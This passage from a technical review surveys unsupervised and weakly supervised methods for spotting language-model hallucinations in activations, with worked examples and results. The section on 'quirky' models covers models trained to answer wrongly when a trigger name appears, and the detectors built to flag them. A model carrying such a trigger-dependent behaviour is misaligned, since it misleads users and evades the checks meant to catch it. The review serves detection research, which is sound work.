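Suppose the reference activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with averages of 0 and variances of 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(10²/100) = 1 from the average, and the point (0, 4) has a distance of √(4²/1) = 4. The first point is farther from the average in straight-line distance, but it has the smaller Mahalanobis distance because reference activations often reach 10 on the first coordinate and almost never reach 4 on the second.

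Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same straight-line distance from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5, because the two coordinates usually have the same sign and those of the second point don't.

This method can solve the toy problem that k-means failed to solve, where the two topics sat at −10 and +10 and true and false answers at −1 and +1. A reference set of only true answers, with a little scatter, might have a variance of 100 along the topic axis and 0.25 along the truth axis. A typical true geography answer then has a distance of 1. A false one has a distance of √(10²/100 + 2²/0.25), or about 4.1, so it stands out even though the topics are much farther apart than the true and false answers.

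*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that ranking activations by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a single Gaussian distribution fitted to the reference set. In many dimensions, even ordinary activations are far from the mean of that distribution. Their average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions an ordinary activation has a distance of about 64. The threshold therefore has to be based on trusted answers that were not used to fit the distribution.

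### Estimating the covariance

The formula needs the inverse of Σ, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. With 1,000 reference answers and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions, because 1,000 points can vary in at most 999. The estimated Σ therefore has no inverse. Any new activation that differed even slightly from the reference answers along one of those directions would be infinitely far away, whether the answer was true or false.

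Adding more reference answers helps slowly. Even with 8,192 reference answers, twice the number of dimensions, the average squared distance of new, ordinary activations is still about twice that of the activations used in the fit, assuming both come from the same Gaussian distribution.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction:

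Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ*sI*

Here *s* is the average of the estimated variances, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimated variances are 100 and 0, then *s* is 50, and λ = 0.1 changes them to 95 and 5. The point (0, 4) now has a distance of about 1.8 instead of infinity. Without using labels, a researcher can choose the λ that makes held-out trusted activations most probable.

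Some researchers instead ignore the correlations or keep only the top few principal components, but both shortcuts can discard the signal. With variances of 100 and 1, keeping only the top component would reduce the distance of (0, 4) from 4 to 0. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring correlations on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They correctly identified the unacceptable sentence in 83.0% of pairs using distances based on the full covariance matrix, compared with 75.5% when they ignored correlations.

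Their accuracy leveled off at about 1,000 reference sentences. They counted every token as a separate point, so this was about 15,000 activations of 768 numbers each. At the same ratio of activations to dimensions, a detector that uses one activation of 4,096 numbers per answer would need about 80,000 trusted answers.

### Local outlier factor

A single cloud poorly describes a reference set that has several clusters. In the toy example, the average of the true answers lies midway between the geography and chemistry answers. An activation at that average would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even though no reference answers are near it.

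Local outlier factor, a method from 2000, instead compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. It uses the distance

reach(*a*, *b*) = max{ *d*(*a*, *b*), core(*b*) }

where core(*b*) is again the distance from *b* to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. The density at *a* is 1 divided by the average reach from *a* to its *k* nearest neighbors. The local outlier factor of *a* is the average density at those neighbors divided by the density at *a*.

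A score near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbors, and a much higher score marks an outlier. If an activation's average reach is 1 and its neighbors' average reach is 0.1, the densities are 1 and 10, and the score is 10. An activation with an average reach of 3 whose neighbors also have an average reach of 3 scores only 1, although it is more isolated than the first. The method needs no covariance matrix, but it needs enough reference answers in every cluster. It also still depends on straight-line distances, so a few dominant coordinates can distort the scores.

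### Subset scanning

A false answer might slightly shift many of the numbers in an activation (its neurons) without moving the activation far in any direction. To detect such patterns, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) searched for a group of sentences and a group of neurons that are unusual together in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*.

They first converted each number into a p-value. For one neuron and one test sentence, this is

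*p* = (1 + number of reference values at least as large) / (1 + number of reference values)

If 4 of 99 reference sentences produce a value at least as large as the test sentence's, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. When the test sentences are normal, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them fall below 0.05. An excess of small p-values suggests that the test sentences' activations differ from those of the reference set.

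The next step scores a group of sentences and neurons. If the group contains *N* p-values and *N*_α of them are below a cutoff α, its score is

|*N*_α − *N*α| / √( *N*α(1 − α) )

and the method keeps the highest score over cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.5. Take 20 sentences and 50 neurons, which give 1,000 p-values. About 50 should fall below 0.05. If 120 do, the score is 70/√47.5, or about 10. A single neuron with two small p-values among the 20 sentences, where one is expected, would score only about 1. Pooling therefore reveals a shift that is too weak to see in one neuron.

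There are too many possible groups of sentences and neurons to try them all, so the algorithm starts with a random group of neurons. It sorts the sentences by their share of small p-values and keeps those above the cutoff that gives the highest score. It then holds those sentences fixed, does the same for the neurons, and repeats until the score stops rising. Because the search maximizes the score, it can return a group even when every test sentence is true, and a high score is less surprising than the formula implies. Neurons are also correlated, so their p-values aren't independent evidence.

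The test used Azaria and Mitchell's statements about cities, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" (true) and "Surrey is a city in Kenya" (false). Each test set had 800 statements, 10% of them false, and the reference set contained only true statements about cities. False statements turned out to shift some neurons up and others down, so Rateike and colleagues tried two ways of covering both directions. One combined a scan for high values with a scan for low values. The other ran three scans for extreme values of either kind, removing the sentences found each time. For comparison, they trained a classifier on labeled statements about other topics. These are the results for OPT-6.7B, an open model released in 2022:

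| Layer | Method | Share of flagged statements that were false | Share of false statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | High and low scans | 0.450 | 0.605 |
| 20 | Three two-sided scans | 0.160 | 0.734 |
| 20 | Labeled classifier | 0.330 | 0.742 |
| 24 | High and low scans | 0.693 | 0.418 |
| 24 | Three two-sided scans | 0.149 | 0.685 |
| 24 | Labeled classifier | 0.274 | 0.752 |

Random flagging would score 0.10 in the third column, so the high and low scans found a real difference. On BERT, an older and smaller model, neither the scans nor the classifier did much better than random flagging.

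Rateike and colleagues conclude that scanning performs about as well as the labeled classifier, but the comparison favors scanning because its reference set included statements about cities and the classifier's training data did not. The results also vary a lot. The 0.693 has a standard deviation of 0.272 across ten test sets, and an appendix gives 0.191 for the same method and share of false statements, without stating the layer. When half of the statements were false, every flagged statement was false, but the scans found only about a quarter of the false ones. An auditor can build a test set with that share of false statements, but this isn't possible when monitoring a model in use, because the person monitoring it can't control how often it is wrong.

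The scan may have detected odd pairings of words instead of falsehood. Azaria and Mitchell made the false statements by swapping in a wrong value, so "Surrey" appears beside "Kenya", a pairing that is probably rare in training text. We can't tell from these statements which one the scan detected.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI ran the most thorough tests of anomaly detection on language models. The tests were part of research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, without knowing beforehand what triggers that process.

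Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the test cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, a model in Bob's context should answer yes if the city is in one of the world's ten most populous countries. This rule sometimes gives the correct answer, but for a bad reason. The 12 datasets of this kind covered arithmetic, geography, science questions and other subjects.

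The reference set came from Alice's easiest questions, and the task was to tell Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. To avoid the covariance problem, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answers. They then replaced the activations with the probes' outputs, one number per layer. Mahalanobis distance on these short vectors reached an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was weakest on three datasets, including the science questions, where the models behaved similarly for both names.

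A detector could score perfectly in these tests just by detecting the name, because every reference prompt contained "Alice" and none contained "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Detection got worse on most datasets, often much worse.

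With the new names, Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. A method called quantum entropy reached 0.936 and 0.791, but it also uses the unlabeled test activations, to find directions in which they vary more than the reference activations do, so it is better suited to reviewing stored answers than to live monitoring.

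The averages conceal large differences between datasets. This table shows the mean AUROC over all detectors for some of them:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
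| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. Some of the detection failures on Llama are uninformative because the model never learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the hemispheres, implication and science datasets. But detection also failed on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn to treat them differently. The science dataset was also flawed because more than 99% of its easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of its hard ones had the answer "false", so all the test questions differed from the reference set.

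Performance also depended heavily on settings. In a blog post on the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI reports that Mahalanobis distance on city populations averaged 0.635 when applied to one layer at a time, but reached 1.000 when the scores from different layers were combined. Keeping only the top principal components lowered the combined result on hemispheres from 0.988 to 0.754, but raised it on sentence implication from 0.568 to 0.673. Local outlier factor on sentence implication rose from 0.513 with activations to 0.925 with estimates of how much replacing each attention head's output would change the model's answer. The researchers could see which settings worked because they knew which prompts were Bob's, but someone without labeled anomalies would have to guess.

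Agreement between several detectors would not resolve this either. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, which suggests that both methods detect the same differences and fail in the same places.

The result most relevant to hallucination is that the detectors also worked on questions where Bob gave the same answer as Alice, and so was right. For Mistral, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where Bob was wrong, and Llama showed the same pattern. Detectors that responded to wrong answers should have done badly when Bob was right, so these were responding to Bob's context or his way of answering.

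### Adding a second reference set

One response is to model hallucinated answers as well as correct ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* with a method called PALE, which uses generated examples. PALE prompts a strong model, usually Claude, to give a helpful and detailed answer to a question, and separately to act as a "hallucination generator" and write a false answer. It uses a further prompt to filter the candidates. PALE then runs the model under study on the question with each answer, records its activations, and fits one cloud to the truthful set and another to the hallucinated set, keeping only the top five principal directions.

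A new answer gets a score based on the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

score = distance to the truthful cloud − distance to the hallucinated cloud

An answer at distance 5 from the truthful cloud and 2 from the hallucinated one scores 5 − 2 = 3, which suggests a hallucination. The paper's formula reverses the subtraction, but this must be a mistake, because the text and worked examples give false answers the higher scores.

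Li, Zhang and colleagues report beating the strongest competitor by 6.55%. This matches their average lead over HaloScope, the pseudo-label method, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The lead was 3.04 points of AUROC for LLaMA, 6.35 for OPT and 10.26 for Qwen. They also report a 6.5% gain for LLaMA alone, which doesn't match their table. The extended version of the paper (2025) uses GPT-4o instead of a text-similarity score to label the answers, and the average lead grows to about 14.5 points.

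Other methods outperformed PALE on some datasets. On TruthfulQA, asking LLaMA whether its answer was true reached an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.732 for PALE. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, PALE reached 0.579 with LLaMA, while a method that measures word overlap between repeated answers reached 0.744. When the researchers fitted PALE on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC ranged from 0.470 to 0.823.

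The method also needs more labeled information than its description suggests. The paper claims that it needs no additional human annotation, but the extended version shows that the hallucination prompt includes the right answer, so the method requires an existing answer key. The prompt for truthful answers doesn't include the right answer, so some of the "truthful" examples may be false. The researchers also tuned the method's settings based on performance on validation data.

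When PALE used only truthful examples, a setup close to ordinary anomaly detection, its AUROC on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 11.7 points. This suggests that hallucinated examples add a good deal of useful information to the truthful ones.

### Unusual and false

All of these detectors except PALE measure how unusual an activation is, but many answers with unusual activations are true. In the toy example, the monitor's reference set covers geography and chemistry. Suppose a correct answer about medieval law sits at +40 on the topic axis. Its Mahalanobis distance is √(40²/100) = 4, almost the same as the 4.1 for a false answer about geography. A correct answer formatted as a table or written in Finnish could score just as high on a detector fitted to English prose.

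Something like this happens in real activations. On the city population questions, EleutherAI found that one of the main directions of variation separated the easy reference questions from hard ones, even though the model was answering both in its normal way. The hard questions were about smaller places, so the direction may just track city size. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that rarer tokens had higher anomaly scores in the lower layers of three older models, and that this effect weakened in higher layers.

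They also tested the opposite case, statements that are wrong or implausible but use ordinary words. They fitted a cloud to everyday British English and scored pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, meaning or plausibility. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the distance identified errors such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" in 97.1% of pairs. But when the pairs differed in plausibility, the average gap in distance between the two sentences was near zero at every layer. One set paired sentences such as "Prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime" with versions that had "sheriffs" instead. The distance identified the less plausible sentence in 48.5% of these pairs, which is about chance. RoBERTa's own word predictions favored the more plausible word in 93.9%, so the model had the relevant information even though implausible sentences didn't produce unusual activations.

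These models were small and read ready-made sentences, and an accusation against a sheriff is unlikely rather than false. Still, a common misconception should be even harder to detect this way. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is fluent and appears often in ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect it to produce an unusual activation. This misconception resembles the association errors that Cheang and colleagues found mixed in with correct answers.

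A detector can still look useful even if it doesn't respond to falsehood. Suppose a model gives 900 answers on familiar topics, of which 5% are false, and 100 on unfamiliar topics, of which 20% are false. A detector that flags only the answers on unfamiliar topics, and flags all of them, catches 20 of the 65 false answers and wrongly flags 80 of the 935 true ones. It can't distinguish true answers from false ones within either group, but its AUROC is 0.61, better than chance, because the model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar topics.

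An unusual activation implies a false answer only if the trusted set contains correct answers of every kind the detector will check, with enough examples of each topic, format, language, length and level of difficulty. Otherwise the detector will flag correct answers of the missing kinds. The trusted set must also exclude false answers, especially popular misconceptions, or the detector will treat them as normal. Its activations must come from the same model, layer and token position as those being checked, ideally from answers the model wrote itself.

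These requirements conflict, because a broad collection of a model's own answers will include errors, and removing them means checking the answers, which is the work that anomaly detection was supposed to avoid. Even a perfect reference set only prevents false alarms. It can't help detect a false answer whose activation looks the same as a correct answer's.

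## Training detectors on labels guessed from unlabeled answers

Unchecked answers are far easier to collect than a trusted reference set, because a deployed model produces them in ordinary use. Several methods therefore use a rule to guess labels for these answers, called pseudo-labels, and train a probe on the guesses.

A probe can be more accurate than the rule that labeled its training data. If a rule mislabels a random 20% of answers, most labels in every part of activation space are still right, and a probe trained on enough of them learns almost the same boundary as one trained on correct labels. More data doesn't correct mistakes with a common cause. If a rule marks every answer on an unfamiliar topic as false, the probe learns to detect unfamiliar topics. Each method's usefulness therefore depends on what its rule measures and when that differs from truth.

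### HaloScope

In HaloScope, Du and colleagues base the rule on how the activations spread. They treat the unlabeled answers as a mixture,

P(unlabeled) = (1 − π) P(true) + π P(hallucinated)

where π is the unknown share of hallucinations. The method has six steps:

1. Run each question and answer through the model and record the last token's activation at one layer.
2. Subtract the average activation from each one, so that the cloud of points is centered on zero.
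3. Stack the centered activations as the rows of a matrix *F* and factor it as *F* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which is called a singular value decomposition. The columns of *V*, written *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, are directions at right angles, ordered by how far the answers spread along them. Σ holds the corresponding singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure that spread. After centering, these are the directions that PCA would find.
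4. Give each centered activation *f* a membership score, ζ = (1/*k*) [σ₁(*f* · *v*₁)² + … + σ*ₖ*(*f* · *v*ₖ)²], where *k* is the number of directions used.
5. Label answers with a score above a threshold *T* as hallucinated and the rest as true.
6. Train a small neural network on these labels, and use its output to score new answers.

Suppose ten answers have centered activations with two coordinates each. On the first coordinate, eight true answers sit at −2 and two false ones sit at 8. On the second, half of each group sits at 1 and half at −1. The top singular vector points along the first coordinate, with a singular value of √(8 × 2² + 2 × 8²), about 12.65. The other points along the second coordinate, with a singular value of √10, about 3.16. Using both directions, each false answer scores (12.65 × 64 + 3.16 × 1)/2, about 406, and each true answer scores (12.65 × 4 + 3.16 × 1)/2, about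 27. Any threshold between these two scores labels all ten answers correctly.

Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most.

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on LLaMA-2-7b-chat. They counted an answer as true if its similarity to the reference answer, as measured by the learned metric BLEURT, was above 0.5. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on labels for the same answers. Its AUROC was 0.774 on TriviaQA, 0.764 on CoQA and 0.940 on TyDiQA-GP, which asks about short passages. On all four datasets, the trained network did better than the membership score alone.

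The small gap between HaloScope and the supervised classifier on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because the test set had only about 200 answers, which gives an AUROC near 0.8 a standard error of roughly 0.03. When Du and colleagues trained HaloScope on 500 unlabeled answers instead of 512, its AUROC dropped from 0.786 to 0.755, a bigger change than the gap. A different random split of the questions gave 0.764. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) later reported an AUROC of 0.706 for HaloScope on the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, slightly lower than that of a score based only on the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

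HaloScope also needs some labels. Du and colleagues held out 100 labeled question-answer pairs from each dataset and used them to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. LLaMA-2-7b has 32 layers, and they tried up to 10 directions, so there were 320 combinations before setting a threshold. The reported scores come from other questions, so the test is fair, but someone without labels would have to guess these settings. Adding up the scores from all layers avoids having to choose one, but it lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.658.

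### When false answers are the majority

Du and colleagues expect hallucinated answers to lie farther from the center because most of a model's answers are true. If true and false answers form two tight groups a distance *D* apart, the average lies between them, at a distance of π*D* from the true group and (1 − π)*D* from the false group. Along that direction, the false answers' scores are therefore

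((1 − π)/π)²

times the true answers' scores. With 20% false answers, as in the example above, the ratio is 16. With 50%, the scores tie. With 60%, the true answers score 2.25 times as high as the false ones, and the rule labels them as hallucinations.

A researcher would need labeled validation answers to notice such a reversal. Most answers could well be false on hard questions, and most of the fresh samples in Akarlar's experiment were wrong. Du and colleagues did not vary the share of false answers in any of their experiments. They did plot the membership scores on TyDiQA-GP, where the true and hallucinated answers separate reasonably well, but HaloScope also had by far its highest AUROC on that dataset.

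The method also assumes that truth is one of the main ways the activations vary. In the earlier toy example, with topics at −10 and +10 and truth at −1 and +1, all 100 answers get the same score because their squared coordinates are all 100 and 1. If 90 of the answers were about geography and 10 about chemistry, centering would put geography at −2 and chemistry at 18. The squares would be 4 and 324, and HaloScope would label the chemistry answers as hallucinations.

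Real activations may be closer to this case than to the favorable one. Wang and colleagues found that truth accounted for a tiny part of the variance in activations at the last token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers. If the same is true of the activations HaloScope uses, its top directions mostly reflect something other than truth. The labels are then useful only to the extent that this other property accompanies errors, as an unfamiliar topic often does.

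### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search relies on logic instead of distance from a center. A clear yes-no question has exactly one right answer, so if "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false. Burns and colleagues look for a direction in activation space that respects this rule:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, and record the last token's activation for both versions.
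2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word.
3. Turn each normalized activation *h* into a probability that the statement is true, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)), where *w* is a direction and *b* is a number.
4. Adjust *w* and *b* to minimize the average over all pairs of

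[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The first term is small when the two add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Both terms are necessary because a probe could make the first term 0 by always giving 0.5, or the second term 0 by always giving 0. With both terms included, those probes have losses of 0.25 and 1.

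The loss does not determine which side of the boundary is true. A probe that gives every true statement a 1 and every false statement a 0 has a loss of 0, and so does a probe that does the opposite. Burns and colleagues chose the version with the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels and means that no result can fall below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the true side without labels, which is to join one statement from each side with "and". One of the two statements is false, so the combined statement is false, and the side it falls on must be the false side. This works only if the probe has separated the statements by truth and the model can handle the combined statement.

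The probes' average accuracy of 71.2% was higher than the 67.2% that Burns and colleagues got by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each answer, with the cutoff set so that half the predictions fell on each side. Putting absurdly wrong answers before each question reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so this may not show that the probe resists false context. Transfer between tasks is better evidence. Probes fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so they had found something that different tasks share.

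### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. Both terms are then 0 for every pair, so the probe has the lowest possible loss even though its output doesn't depend on the correct answer. A second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. If the confidence term is changed to treat high and low probabilities alike, then for any such probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss.

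These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that a single direction in a real model's activations can produce one or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In their "Banana" and "Shed" test, many of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the movie reviews perfectly by the added word.

In a subtler test, the task was to identify the topic of short texts. The prompt included worked examples by a character called Alice, who gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company because she disliked capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. These probes remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, so the result depends on the method as well as the prompt.

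Prompt wording affected classifier accuracy even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, classifiers trained on Chinchilla's activations were more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally. A researcher without labels has no principled way to choose between these prompts.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how an added word can affect the comparison between two versions of a question even though it appears in both. Suppose the model's activations contain the product of two numbers. The first is +1 for a statement ending in "positive" and −1 for one ending in "negative". The second is +1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed". In a "Banana" pair, the product is +1 for the positive statement and −1 for the negative one, and in a "Shed" pair it is the reverse. The product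 therefore changes sign within every pair, as truth does. Its average over all the positive statements is 0, so the normalization in step 2 doesn't remove it.

To fix this, they cluster the pairs before normalizing. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels truth but keeps the added word, then group the averages with HDBSCAN and normalize each group separately. Among "Banana" pairs alone, the product is +1 for every positive statement, so subtracting the group's average removes it. On Mistral-7B, clustering raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search in the random-word test from 0.53 to 0.77. A simpler method that uses the top principal component of the differences improved from 0.51 to 0.81, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94.

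Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the result with Alice's implied opinion on three other models, where ordinary contrast-consistent search was accurate. This failure to replicate weakens the experiment as evidence about models in general, but it doesn't affect the theorems. Clustering also doesn't solve the problem that most worries Farquhar and colleagues. A model that predicts human text well probably represents what many different people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

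More recent tests on ordinary text support the objection. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used real political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods did well when prompted about leaning but poorly when prompted about accuracy, because leaning was the more prominent feature. Combining several unsupervised probes, or combining unsupervised training with labels from an easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

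Another of their tests varied the share of correct examples in the training data. This share matters a great deal for a model that is usually right, because normalization can erase the truth signal when nearly all the examples are true. Suppose the activations for "Is this statement true? Yes" sit at +1 on a truth axis when the statement is true and −1 when it is false. If half the statements are true, the variance along that axis is 1. If 99% are true, the average is 0.98 and the variance is only about 0.04, so almost any other feature can be more prominent. Contrast-consistent search therefore works best with balanced data, whereas HaloScope needs false answers to be a clear minority.

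The method is also awkward to apply to open-ended answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even contrast-consistent search needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. In Du and colleagues' comparison on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.613 when trained on human-written answers and 0.680 when trained on the model's own answers.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

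Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, assumes that a model's answers vary more in meaning when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A researcher samples several answers to one question, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates

*H* = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …)

In the simplest version, *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If six of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the entropy is about 0.90. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong to the same group, so this difference in wording doesn't affect the entropy.

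If all ten answers were Sydney, the entropy would be 0, so a misconception that the model repeats consistently gets the same score as a fact it knows. The opposite mistake occurs with questions such as "Name a river in France", where ten different correct answers can produce high entropy. Entropy is also computed once per question, so the six correct answers of Canberra and the four wrong ones all get 0.90.

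Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* that sampling and grouping many answers is slow. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, require that work only during training. The researcher calculates the semantic entropy of the model's answers to each training question, labels it high or low, and trains a probe to predict the label from an activation. After training, the probe needs only one pass through the model. But even a perfect probe of this kind would miss a misconception that the model always repeats, because it predicts only whether the model's answers disagree.

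Du and colleagues trained HaloScope's classifier on labels from semantic entropy instead of the membership score. On TruthfulQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.622 for semantic entropy as a direct score and 0.786 for the usual HaloScope labels. Training on the guessed labels helped a little, but it couldn't make up for semantic entropy being poorly suited to these questions.

### Matching names from Wikipedia

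MIND, which Su and colleagues published in 2024, generates its own training data. According to Srey and colleagues, it cuts off a Wikipedia article and has a model write the next sentence. It then compares the names in that sentence with those in the article's real next sentence, and labels the model's version a hallucination if they don't match. No one has to label anything by hand, but the method relies on Wikipedia for the correct answers.

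This label measures whether the model continued the article as its human editors did. Srey and colleagues give the example of a continuation saying that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal. The statement is true, but MIND labels it a hallucination because the names differ from those in the original sentence. MIND could also miss a false sentence that connected the right names in the wrong way.

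In Srey and colleagues' tests, MIND's probe reached about 70% accuracy on held-out examples with MIND's own labels, but averaged only 50.7 to 54.1% on three other collections of statements. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because MIND normally reads the activations of the model that wrote the text, and Srey and colleagues used those of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Still, the results suggest that the probe had learned something specific to its Wikipedia sentences.

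### The model's own verification

Srey and colleagues' own method, IRIS, prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about whether each statement is true and records the last activation of that reasoning. The model also gives a probability that the statement is correct, which becomes the pseudo-label. A probe then learns to predict the pseudo-label from the activation.

Because many of these labels are wrong, IRIS gradually mixes them with the probe's own predictions. The training target is

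*t* = β × pseudo-label + (1 − β) × current prediction

With β = 0.8, a pseudo-label of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.8. The training loss also penalizes very confident predictions, since the target may be wrong.

This table compares the accuracy of IRIS with that of the best prompt for asking the same Llama model directly, and with the same kind of probe trained on real labels:

| Statements | Best direct prompt | IRIS | Probe with real labels |
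|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (mostly simple facts) | 87.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers) | 63.7% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| HELM (continuations of Wikipedia text) | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

IRIS performs almost as well as the labeled probe on simple facts, but not on text that other models wrote. Its accuracy on HaluEval2 may also overstate how well it detects hallucinations. On the general-knowledge part of that dataset, IRIS, SAPLMA and the labeled probe all scored 93.22%, probably because each gave nearly every statement the same label.

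The pseudo-label measures how confident the model is after checking, so it is wrong when the model has the facts wrong. If Llama rates a common misconception at 0.95, the probe learns to treat similar activations as signs of truth. Srey and colleagues also had the model write its own training set of 32 statements, half of them supposedly false. One statement in the false half was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was its motto for years. The probe still averaged 86.3% on True-False, so a few such mistakes do limited harm when most labels are right.

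Stated confidence is also sensitive to how the prompt is worded. When the prompt suggested that the answer was false, the model gave every statement a probability of 0, which made the labels useless. Badly worded prompts about math problems had nearly the same effect. Labels based on disagreement between repeated answers did much worse than stated confidence on True-False (73.9% accuracy) but better on HaluEval2 (74.4%). The best source of pseudo-labels therefore depends on the data, and it is hard to tell which to use without some real labels.

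### Starting from a few labels

Park and colleagues' Truthfulness Separator Vector starts from 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets. The method doesn't rely on true and false answers already being far apart. It learns a single vector *v* that pushes them apart when added to the activations at an intermediate layer:

*h* ← *h* + λ*v*

The researcher adds the vector after the model has finished writing, when the answer goes through the model again, so it doesn't change the text. The method then takes the last token's activation at the final layer, scales it to length 1, and compares it with two prototypes, which are average directions for true and hallucinated answers. The probability that an answer is true is

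e^(κ*s*₁) / (e^(κ*s*₁) + e^(κ*s*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are its cosine similarities to the true and hallucinated prototypes. Park and colleagues set κ to 10, so similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts *v* to make these probabilities match the labels.

The second stage adds unlabeled answers. An algorithm called optimal transport assigns each one a soft label that stays close to the model's probabilities, while making the overall share of true answers match the share among the labeled examples. If the probabilities alone would mark 70 of 100 answers as true, but only half of the labeled examples are true, the algorithm shifts the labels of roughly the 20 least certain of those 70 to hallucinated. The method then adds the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training set and retrains the vector.

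With LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the labeled examples alone gave an AUROC of 0.809. Adding the pseudo-labeled answers raised it to 0.842, and using real labels for all the training answers gave 0.855. On the other three datasets, the pseudo-labels raised AUROC by 0.032 to 0.049. The vector is essential, because prototypes fitted to the unchanged activations scored only 0.522 on TruthfulQA.

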